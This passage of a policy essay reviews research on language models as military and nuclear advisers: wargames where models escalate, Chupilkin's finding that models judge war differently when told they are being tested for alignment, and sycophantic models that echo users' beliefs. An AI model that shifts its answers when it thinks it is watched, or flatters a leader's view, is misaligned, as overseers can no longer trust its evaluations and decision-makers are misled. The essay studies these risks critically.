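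*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models by having them play eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to a nuclear strike. All five models showed some escalation, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, notes in a policy brief that the most escalatory model was also the only one without training on human feedback, which teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

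Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave one fictional crisis near Taiwan both to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each team advised the US president and could choose from 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

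Only some of the differences favoured force. On the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to use a new AI weapon for targeting. The models were also poor at imitating particular kinds of people. The results did not change significantly when Lamparth and colleagues described the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

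Instructions sometimes had an odd effect. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when told these priorities, perhaps because it gave so much weight to the first.

### Nuclear crises between models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games, with each model playing each of the others six times and itself once. On every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

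| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic nuclear strikes | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and these replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

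It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A player about to lose at a fixed time has little to gain from waiting, so W (as defined earlier) is very low and threats have less effect. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

Payne's most important finding for deterrence is that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Conflict accelerated when both sides were highly credible. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* reports that after one side used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available, although they sometimes reduced the violence.

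These results suggest, but don't establish, that the models were hard to deter. Payne did not randomly vary how credible a threat was, and players probably make their most credible threats in the worst crises. The 25% figure also needs to be compared with how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had used a nuclear weapon. If that rate was only 10%, nuclear use would have made them more likely to back off.

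League and Dawson (2026), analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that much of the escalation in games with AI players comes from how the games are designed. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers. Both sides avoided war when they chose their own aims, and again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

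League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the objectives and the menu separately. They also contrast their results with a 95% rate of tactical nuclear use in Payne's simulations, but Payne gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations. He reports tactical use separately for each model, at rates between 64% and 86%, so these rates do not show in how many of the 21 games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon.

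If objectives do cause the escalation, officials could change the advice by changing the question, which is much easier than retraining a model. But governments usually ask for advice because they want something, and a staff officer who asks how to end a dispute on favourable terms has given the model the same kind of objective.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie (War on the Rocks, 2026) blame the training data, which they think contain far more about coercion than about de-escalation. They also think treating games between models as wargames is a category error, because wargames exist to study how people think. That criticism applies to using Payne's games to predict how human leaders would fight, but less to using them to find out what a model might advise.

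### What models weigh when they recommend war

The political scientist Maxim Chupilkin tested single decisions in *The Prompt War* (2025) because long games produce complicated results. Chupilkin gave GPT-4o mini 640 descriptions of a possible military intervention, 100 times each. The model played the leader of a nuclear-armed power and rated its willingness to invade from 0 to 100, with an average of 34.9.

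High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Military deaths, civilian deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10. These drawbacks mattered more when support and the chance of victory were both high. An adviser weighing drawbacks against benefits would show this pattern, because a drawback can change the decision only if the war otherwise looks attractive. The scale could also explain it, since the model never gave a score below 5 and had little room to lower one already near the bottom.

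The model's average score for willingness to fight was highest, at 43.4, in the scenario about defending a partner against a great power. But the published question is about invading "Country B", which is the partner in that scenario, so the score is hard to interpret.

A second experiment covered 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked each model to rate 32 versions of a war ten times. He then repeated the experiment with an added sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. Willingness to start the war fell in all 20 models, from an average of 20.7 to 7.3.

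The extra sentence also changed what influenced the models. The table gives each factor's effect in standard deviations because scores varied much less with the extra sentence.

| Factor | Without the extra sentence | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Civilian deaths | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Military deaths | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

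The models became more cautious but less responsive to military deaths and economic cost, both of which an opponent could threaten to inflict. A leader who followed their advice would start fewer wars but would also be less likely to change course when an opponent raised the expected losses. A safety test that recorded only the average score would miss the second effect. However, neither of Chupilkin's experiments varied the chance of retaliation, so they measure responses to losses that analysts predict, not to an opponent's threats.

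*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country in a simulated board game against an opponent that could not strike back. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics, and they said that the leadership expected to win. Even when their side was already winning comfortably, five of the models recommended a nuclear launch in most runs in each of the four prompt languages.

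Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in that situation when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. In a further test, Touchent told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese, where it often raised moral objections. There were only 30 runs in each condition, but the differences are too large to be chance. The opponent had no means of threatening anyone, so this restraint was not deterrence. In a real crisis, two governments that consulted the same model in different languages might receive different advice.

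AI recommendations also depend on which country the model is advising. In December 2026 Scale AI, which develops AI systems for the US military, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, published a benchmark of 151 nuclear-policy scenarios written by experts. They collected about 380,000 responses from eight models. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 8% of the time and others about 23%.

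That gap could reflect a stereotype of North Korea or a reasonable view that a weaker country depends more on its nuclear weapons, and the benchmark cannot separate the two. In an older CSIS test of conventional foreign policy, *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models instead gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. A general claim that AI favours force would therefore be wrong for many combinations of model, country and question.

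### Making the advice calmer

Some ways to reduce escalation are simple. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' wargame with a small open model, Mistral-7B. They changed either the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, and ran each version ten times.

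| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Asking the model to balance its objectives against the risk of an unwanted response | 28% |
| Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting | 57% |

Telling the model about escalation had far less effect than asking it to plan how to avoid escalation. Lowering the temperature probably helped by suppressing unlikely choices, including the rare nuclear strike. If a model's most likely answer were to attack, a lower temperature would make it recommend attack more consistently.

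Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they tested only one small model, and they acknowledge that their game does not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. Their most effective prompt asked about de-escalation. If that makes the advice calmer, an official who wants a war can instead ask for the best ways to prevail, and may get advice that is just as one-sided.

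### When caution invites attack

An adviser who always recommended restraint would be safe only if the opponent did not exploit it. A December 2023 wargame held by George Mason University's National Security Institute illustrates the danger. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the scenario, in which an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces block attempts to help it. Two American councils managed the crisis separately, one made up of people and the other simulated by GPT-4. Members of the institute's staff played China and responded to each council in turn.

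The human council threatened force, imposed broad sanctions and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade. GPT-4 mostly favoured high-level diplomacy and limited responses. China backed down when it faced the human council, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. Jaffer and Jones think GPT-4's evident preference for avoiding confrontation encouraged the attack.

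The human council had privately decided not to use force to defend those islands, because it thought nobody could hold them. Its firmness was partly a bluff, which seems to have worked. Late in the game, after a Chinese build-up, GPT-4 did signal that it was willing to escalate, but by then the Chinese team may have made up its mind. In the terms used earlier, the cautious council lowered China's estimate of r. This affected China's willingness to attack, not whether the American side could itself be deterred.

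This evidence comes from only one game against each council. If China had decided by coin toss each time, there would still have been a 25% chance that it would attack when facing the AI council but not when facing the human one. The people playing China were Americans, and they could hear some of the human council's discussions. A cautious group of people might have fared as badly as GPT-4. The National Security Institute's next published game, described in *Playing the Adversary* (2026), did not repeat the comparison. AI played Russia against NATO defence attachés, and the organisers were testing the AI opponent, not the human decisions.

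The game gives one hint about AI as an adviser. GPT-4 suggested measures the human council had not considered, such as plans to evacuate people and counter Chinese propaganda. Council members said afterwards that they would probably have considered these measures, and often adopted them, if their staff or an AI assistant had proposed them. They probably had less need for its advice on whether to confront China, because they already had strong views on that.

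### What people do after hearing the advice

In all of these simulations, a model's choice took effect without a person in between. The Israeli and American experiments described earlier tested people who received advice, but most concerned targets or technologies in a war that had already begun. *AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by Tao, comes closer to a leader's decision to start a war.

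Tao gave 113 people five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had less than two minutes to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear attack and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw what they believed was an AI system's assessment. They learned the true outcome of the first four crises. In the fifth, the indicators did not look alarming, but the supposed AI system put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

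| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one serious error in the first four | 9.1% |

The percentages fit 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, so a few different decisions would have changed the result considerably. Most participants said they had no significant expertise. Tao's study also had no group with a human adviser, and people might have followed a confident general just as readily as they followed the AI.

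The recommendation may have made little difference. Participants generally launched once they put the chance of attack above about 61%, so anyone who fully believed the AI system's figure of 67% would probably have launched without being told to. An experimenter would have to give some people the figure alone and others the figure with a recommendation to wait to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the figure.

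The most encouraging result came from the third group, where seeing the AI fail once brought the launch rate back to that of people with no AI advice. Militaries could build such failures into staff training exercises, but doing the same for a president would be harder. People might also discount a correct warning from an AI adviser they had seen fail.

Rautenbach's *Play to prevent* describes experimental wargames that isolate the effect of AI decision support by giving it to only some players. Researchers could use such games to study Tao's question with officials, in conditions closer to a real crisis than a survey provides. None of the experiments discussed here varied both the recommendation and the strength of the opponent's threat, so none shows whether AI advice makes people easier or harder to deter.

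### An adviser that agrees

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) worry that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots. It could do this through sycophancy, for example, by agreeing with the user too readily. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. As Chupilkin notes, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that models adjust their answers to match what users believe.

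Suppose the leader in the first table thinks there is a 60% chance that an opponent is bluffing. That makes r 0.4, well above the 0.23 needed for the threat to work, so the leader holds back. The leader then asks an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and the adviser agrees that it is a bluff. If the adviser judged independently, the chance of a bluff rises to 86% and r falls to 0.14, so the leader attacks. But if the adviser would have agreed whatever the truth was, its answer is not evidence, and r should still be 0.4. A leader who mistakes this agreement for independent confirmation will attack when the threat should have deterred them.

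The same adviser would make a leader who began by believing the threat surer that it was real, and so more peaceful. A leader who feared an attack would become more afraid. Sycophancy therefore strengthens a leader's first impression, whether that impression favours force or restraint, and makes it harder for an opponent to change the leader's mind with a later signal.

Experiments with ordinary users support the first step in this argument. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) found that short political conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and saw them as less biased. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that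 flattering advice about personal disputes made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

People's preference for agreeable chatbots may matter more for leaders than for anyone else, because leaders can choose their advisers and few people can stop them from replacing one that disagrees. However, a quarrel between friends is very different from a nuclear crisis, and a head of government has other advisers.

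The CSIS and Scale AI benchmark provides some evidence that models can resist user pressure towards the most extreme option. Adding sentences that pressed for a nuclear strike changed each model's rate of nuclear recommendations by at most about 8 percentage points, and for five of the eight models the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The results are weaker evidence about subtler questions, such as whether an opponent is bluffing, where a model can agree with its user without recommending anything shocking.

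### Autocrats and cabinets

Autocrats had trouble getting honest advice long before AI. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could make the problem worse. Democratic leaders can learn that a policy is failing from elections, open criticism and a free press. An autocrat who suppresses these may hope to use machine learning instead, to infer what people think from what they do. But people who fear the government hide their views, and officials who fear it falsify their reports. A system trained on such data repeats the regime's own assumptions, but its output looks like objective analysis. If the government then acts on that analysis, its actions distort the next round of data.

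In Chupilkin's first experiment, high domestic support raised the model's willingness to invade more than anything else did. Domestic support is also what an autocrat's data are most likely to exaggerate. An inflated estimate of it could therefore lead the model to recommend war when it would otherwise have advised against it, even if the military forecast was accurate.

Farrell and colleagues wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and their argument is theoretical. The distortion should be worst in information about the autocrat's own country and army, which affects p, because the police can frighten citizens into faking support. It should be smaller in information about the enemy's ability to retaliate, because satellites can photograph the enemy's missiles. Frightened intelligence officers could still distort r. In the 1980s, for example, KGB officers looking for signs of an American attack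 collected evidence for what their leaders already believed.

Democratic governments have their own version of the problem in groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the way members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh of the Carnegie Endowment are among those who have suggested that AI could affect groupthink in a national security crisis.

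This could happen even if the AI system is good. Suppose five advisers judge independently whether an opponent will retaliate, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority will be right 84% of the time. Now suppose all five adopt the answer of one AI system that is right 80% of the time. Each adviser has improved, but the group is right only 80% of the time. It is also unanimous whenever it is wrong, so the leader gets no warning from dissent. The loss is smaller in practice because real advisers are never fully independent. A system that was right 90% of the time would be better than the vote.

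Simulated advisers may not supply the missing dissent. Lamparth and colleagues had their models write out discussions between the members of each team, and found a "farcical harmony" in them. A government that replaced part of a debate with simulated experts could receive the same opinion from all of them. Assigning a person or a separate AI system to argue against the recommendation might help, provided the second system does not use the same model and data as the first.

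### What a frightened adviser won't say

AI could also give leaders advice they don't want to hear, since a language model has no career to protect. An official who tells a president that a war will go badly risks losing influence or a job, and in some countries much more. The memo that Alex de Waal obtained from Claude included a low estimate of the chance of Iranian collapse and a warning about the Strait of Hormuz, both of which an official might hesitate to deliver.

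De Waal, however, was not a president who had already made up his mind. The model's candour also depends on who buys the system and writes its instructions, and officials who are afraid to contradict a leader may also be afraid to install software that does. A leader who dislikes a model's answer can also ask again. In the CSIS and Scale AI benchmark, models gave the same answer five times in a row to only 43% of the escalation questions on average. If a model has a 10% chance of recommending a nuclear option each time, a leader who asks five times has a 41% chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

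Staff can make this harder by asking the question before the leader has expressed a view, repeating it many times and reporting how often each answer came up. They can also ask it once as if the leader favoured force and once as if the leader opposed it. If the recommendation changes, it reflects the leader's preference as well as the crisis. Finally, they can vary the strength of the opponent's threat. If the advice stays the same, it has not taken that threat into account, and the leader should know this before following it.

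## Less time to decide, or more

Staff need time to test an AI system's advice, and leaders need time to respond to a threat if it is to deter them. A leader has to notice the threat, weigh it, decide to hold back and get orders to the armed forces early enough for the opponent to see the forces stop. If this takes twelve hours and an ultimatum allows six, the threat will fail even if the leader believes it completely.

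A leader in a hurry has less chance to correct a first estimate of success (p) or retaliation (r). A deadline can also lower the value of waiting (W), for instance if the leader expects to lose any missiles still in their silos when it passes. AI that speeds up analysis can help the leader correct the estimates, but it doesn't raise the value of waiting, which in this example depends on where the missiles are.

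### The time budget

In a missile attack, a leader's decision time is the warning time minus the time it takes to detect the launch, assess it and carry out an order. The minutes in this table are illustrative.

| | Warning | Detection | Assessment | Execution | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 25 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| AI halves assessment | 25 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| The enemy's operations also speed up | 15 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

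Faster analysis nearly doubles the leader's time in the second row, but a faster enemy more than cancels that gain in the third. Even instant assessment would only bring the leader's time in the third row back to six minutes. AI can save at most the time assessment used to take, while an enemy can keep reducing the warning time to zero.

Published figures are rough. Intercontinental missiles take about 30 minutes to reach their targets, according to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. The New World's *The brain and the bomb* puts the American procedure for retaliating at 15 minutes. If both figures are right, detection and assessment have to fit into the remaining 15 minutes, and faster analysis could give the president only part of that time.

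According to the same article, about 60 minutes would pass in Britain between the prime minister's order and the first missile launch. That is twice the flight time of an incoming missile, so the formula gives a negative decision time for a British prime minister. Britain can accept this because its missiles are on submarines at sea, which an attack on land would not destroy. The US president faces a deadline because some American missiles are in fixed silos and may be destroyed unless they are launched before enemy warheads arrive.

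Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argue in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the United States could remove most of this pressure by giving up its land-based missiles, because it could then wait until it had verified that a nuclear strike had landed. Waiting would give a president far more time than any software could, but the strike might kill the president or cut communications with the submarines. Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist quoted in The New European, says the 15-minute limit is the one thing he would remove from the American procedure.

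### Maven and the war with Iran

The best-known figures on AI and speed come from targeting. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System. By the end of the first month, the total had reached 13,000. That is about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every three minutes over the month.

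Neither figure measures how long anyone took to decide. Many people work on targets at the same time, and planners usually prepare the opening strikes of a war well before it starts. The totals also depend on how many aircraft and missiles were available, so they don't show how much slower the campaign would have been without Maven.

Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI may pick targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Rosen and Anderson-Samways (*AI Decision Support Systems*) point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets. They want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage.

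Spending ten minutes on each of 13,000 targets would take about 2,200 hours, which just nine people working eight hours a day could manage in a month. Reviewing every target at five stages would take about 45 people. Extra reviewers can't create more time when a target is about to move, but for other targets, a military that reviews too quickly is short of staff or patience. Hiring can't add to a head of government's time in the same way, because only one person holds the office.

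One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though published counts differ. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which develops Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly included Anthropic's model Claude, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that he did not know whether Claude played any part in the strike.

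If outdated intelligence was the cause, haste on the day may have mattered less than the failure to correct the record, which officials could have done at any time before the war. Still, a fast campaign gives people fewer chances to notice that a record looks wrong. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged. He thinks AI that merely copies existing military tasks could produce the same errors faster.

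Fast targeting mostly changes what happens after a head of government decides to fight. In March the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, praised AI tools for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". That is an advantage in battle, but it also leaves the enemy no chance to give in. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so someone else had to receive any American demand and persuade the rest of the government to accept it.

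Faster strikes also bring the next political decision forward. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July Cooper was telling Washington his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. They may have mistaken a high chance of hitting the targets for a high chance of winning the war (p).

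None of this gave the president less time to decide whether to start the war, because the United States and Israel chose the date. Deterrence is meant to influence the decision to attack, and leaders considering an attack can usually take another day to decide. The main exception is when they believe the enemy is about to strike first.

### A president facing a missile warning

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute built a virtual-reality simulation of that situation called The Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries a president's launch codes. They collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

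In *15 minutes to save the world*, Borger (2021) describes taking part in a simulation as a Guardian reporter. A siren sounds in the Oval Office and an officer leads the president to an underground room. Sensors have detected 299 Russian missiles, probably aimed at American missile silos, and officials expect two million American deaths. A general warns that the country will lose all its land-based missiles unless the president decides within 12 minutes and 44 seconds. The president has three written options, which would kill between 5 million and 45 million Russians.

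Borger spent several minutes trying to think with the siren blaring before he remembered that he could order someone to turn it off. He asked his aides whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning, and they said they couldn't be sure. He rejected all three options and ordered that an attack go ahead only if the missiles landed, confirming the warning.

Few others did anything similar. Kütt told Borger that most people picked an escalatory option and very few decided not to respond. According to Riles in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Weiner later said that two-thirds launched, even when they had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be false. Weiner thinks some people chose an option just to make the experience stop.

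The countdown may not be the main reason for the participants' decisions. The general framed the choice as saving the missiles, the papers listed only ways to attack, and the noise made it hard to think. To find out how much the clock mattered, researchers would have to compare these participants with people who faced the same warning but had an hour to decide. Tao's survey of simulated crises offers evidence about reliance on machines, but it has the same limitation. Everyone was in a hurry, so those who followed the AI system might have done so even with more time.

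More time to decide would probably help. Trinkunas and Lin cite psychological research showing that intense time pressure lowers the quality of decisions and leads people to rely on mental shortcuts. The mathematical model in *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) assumes, without testing, that stress distorts judgement and that time to decide reduces the distortion. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that time pressure also makes AI recommendations hard to verify. A leader with no time to check a recommendation can only accept it or ignore it.

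But mental shortcuts can also favour restraint. Petrov relied on one when he judged that the 1983 alarm was false. Time pressure is likely to make leaders depend more on what they already believe, which would be dangerous if they expect an attack but might be reassuring if they distrust alarms.

Presidents could behave differently from students and policy professionals, whose choices had no real consequences. But presidents may not be much better prepared. Weiner and Kütt found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill of this decision.

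A two-thirds launch rate would make the American threat to retaliate very credible, but deterrence needs far less. In the earlier nuclear example, a retaliation risk of about 0.25% was enough. A high launch rate is dangerous when warnings are wrong. Even if two independent systems give the alarm and the chance of attack is 91%, 9 in every 100 such alarms are false. Leaders who launched two-thirds of the time would answer 6 of those 9 with a nuclear strike. A president with more time, who launched less often on an unconfirmed warning, would give up very little deterrence.

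### Options, numbers and attention

People in a hurry tend to choose from the options in front of them. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a later survey experiment in which Weiner found that more people declined to launch when "don't launch" appeared on the list. Many of those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. They were free to refuse even when that option wasn't listed, but it seems not to have occurred to them. Weiner wants advisers to present the choice not to launch as prominently as the others.

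Adding options can also make people more willing to use force. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic and Lin summarise an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Respondents considered a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner and without further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6% among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told it would kill two million. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

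The respondents then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. The larger strike had made the smaller one look moderate. An AI system that quickly writes a long list of military options could have the same effect on a leader, even if every option is sound and every casualty estimate is accurate.

These respondents were answering a survey, without the time pressure of an incoming attack, so extra time alone may not solve the problem. The victims were also Iranians, so the survey measured how much respondents cared about harm to the other side. That isn't evidence about deterrence, which depends on harm to the leader's own side (C). If leaders are equally numb to deaths among their own people, making a threat more destructive would add little to deterrence, and an opponent would do better to make it more believable.

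Leaders also have limited attention. Slovic and Lin argue that a leader focused on saving troops or ending a war can overlook the famine and ruined climate that might follow a nuclear war. Rose McDermott, a political scientist, lists this "prominence effect" as one of four biases in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*. The other three are overconfidence, the planning fallacy (underestimating how long things will take) and the illusion of validity (trusting a judgement because the evidence seems to fit together).

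Slovic and Lin fear that AI will add to the strain, because reports and images can now arrive faster than anyone can absorb them. In one of their examples, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving during an exercise, and a worried official takes the movement as possible preparation for an attack. Reading about earlier exercises might have led the official to a calmer conclusion, but someone with six minutes who needs one minute per report can read only six of thirty reports.

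AI is an obvious candidate to choose those six reports. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer, warns in *The Triage Trap* that this choice can settle the decision before a commander has begun to think. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias because the commander never sees the alternatives. If the reports about retaliation are among the twenty-four that the software leaves out, a threat can fail to deter even though no one judged it empty.

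Talbert proposes that software show competing explanations and alternative options, and hide how confident it is until the user has recorded a judgement. He also wants commanders to explain in one sentence why a target is legitimate before they approve it. He has not tested these measures, and he concedes that people under pressure may treat them as a formality. A useful version of the one-sentence rule for a head of government would require an explanation of how the enemy is likely to respond.

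### When AI slows a decision

AI can also make people take longer to decide. Christopher Whyte, who teaches at Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals for the article "Bolts from the blue". He compared crises with no AI, crises in which AI supported decisions, and crises in which AI had authority to decide. According to the school, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence when AI had that authority. When AI was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people usually do in a crisis.

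A leader with an AI adviser is closer to the second group, so the result suggests that advice alone may not change how long leaders deliberate. Whyte attributes the hesitation to uncertainty about what the new tool can do, who is in command, and who is morally responsible. He doubts that familiarity with the technology would be enough to remove the hesitation.

A short deadline could blur the difference between advising on a decision and making it. A leader with one minute to consider a single recommendation is making the decision in name only, and might hesitate, as Whyte's participants did, or simply approve it. Hesitation doesn't always lead to restraint, because a leader who asks for more intelligence may receive it and then attack with greater confidence.

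Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, reached a similar view by a different method. They gathered experts on technology and on the region to discuss an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and offered them an AI assistant that could suggest military actions and predict the consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the assistant worked and the reasons for its recommendations, and they also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. The assistant gave them another source of advice, and they had to decide how far to trust it.

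Other delays came from AI that leaders weren't using themselves. The experts considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would need time to confirm it was fake, while the public might already be demanding a tougher response. The experts also found it hard to interpret China's moves when they didn't know whether a person or a machine had chosen them.

This was a discussion among experts, and officials in a real crisis might ask fewer questions, particularly about software they had used for years. That would save time but could encourage groupthink. Chivvis and Kavanagh see some benefit in the slower process when an AI system raises neglected options or challenges assumptions, because these are worth discussing. They also warn that a government that takes too long loses the initiative and can only react.

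### Restraint or paralysis

A delay helps if a leader can use it to learn something that could change the decision, and can still act later. Suppose a single alarm during a crisis puts the chance of attack at 50%. As in the earlier example, a surprise attack would make waiting worse by 200, so the value of waiting falls from −20 to −120. Striking is worth −40, so the leader strikes.

Suppose a second, independent warning system can report in five minutes. Half the time it will also sound the alarm, which raises the chance of attack to 99%, and the leader still strikes. The other half of the time it will detect nothing, which lowers the chance of attack to 1%. Waiting is then worth −22, and the leader holds back. The five-minute delay therefore prevents half of the strikes, nearly all of which would have been mistakes.

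A leader who has six or eleven minutes to decide can wait the five minutes for a second report, but a leader who has one minute can't. This is the best argument for using AI to speed up assessment, provided that officials spend the time they save on another check. Waiting for the second report improves the average result from −40 to −31, so it is worthwhile unless the delay itself worsens the result by more than 9. A five-minute delay does almost no harm if the leader's missiles are on submarines, but it could mean losing the whole force if they are in silos.

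In a slower crisis, the harm from delay depends on what the opponent can do in the meantime. If Chinese ships are only holding a blockade, the United States loses little by questioning an AI system for a day. But if Chinese troops are landing on an island and can take it in two days, a government that needs three days to agree on a response will be too late. Chinese leaders who knew this would put the chance of an effective response near zero, and the American threat would stop deterring them.

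Talbert similarly would let machines act at full speed in missile defence, where survival depends on seconds, but would deliberately slow down strategic strikes, where a mistake could widen the war. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at US Strategic Command, suggests in NTI's *Risky Business* that the rules could require a president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council when a nuclear decision is not urgent. He sees little benefit in letting a president decide alone in such cases.

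A rule like this would cover many of the decisions that deterrence is meant to influence, because leaders who start wars usually choose the timing. Its weak point is the word "urgent". An AI system that reports a likely enemy attack can make a war of choice look like an emergency, and a leader who wants to avoid the consultation has a motive to believe the report. Someone other than the leader would have to judge whether there is time to consult.

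## Threatening a leader who has an AI adviser

An opponent who wants to deter a leader controls only the signals it sends, not how long the leader deliberates or which software the leader consults. It can threaten to retaliate, which raises the leader's estimate of retaliation (r), and it can offer an assurance of restraint, which protects the value of waiting (W). When the leader relies on an AI adviser, both signals reach software and staff first, and they may pass on the threat but lose the assurance.

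### What gets through to the leader

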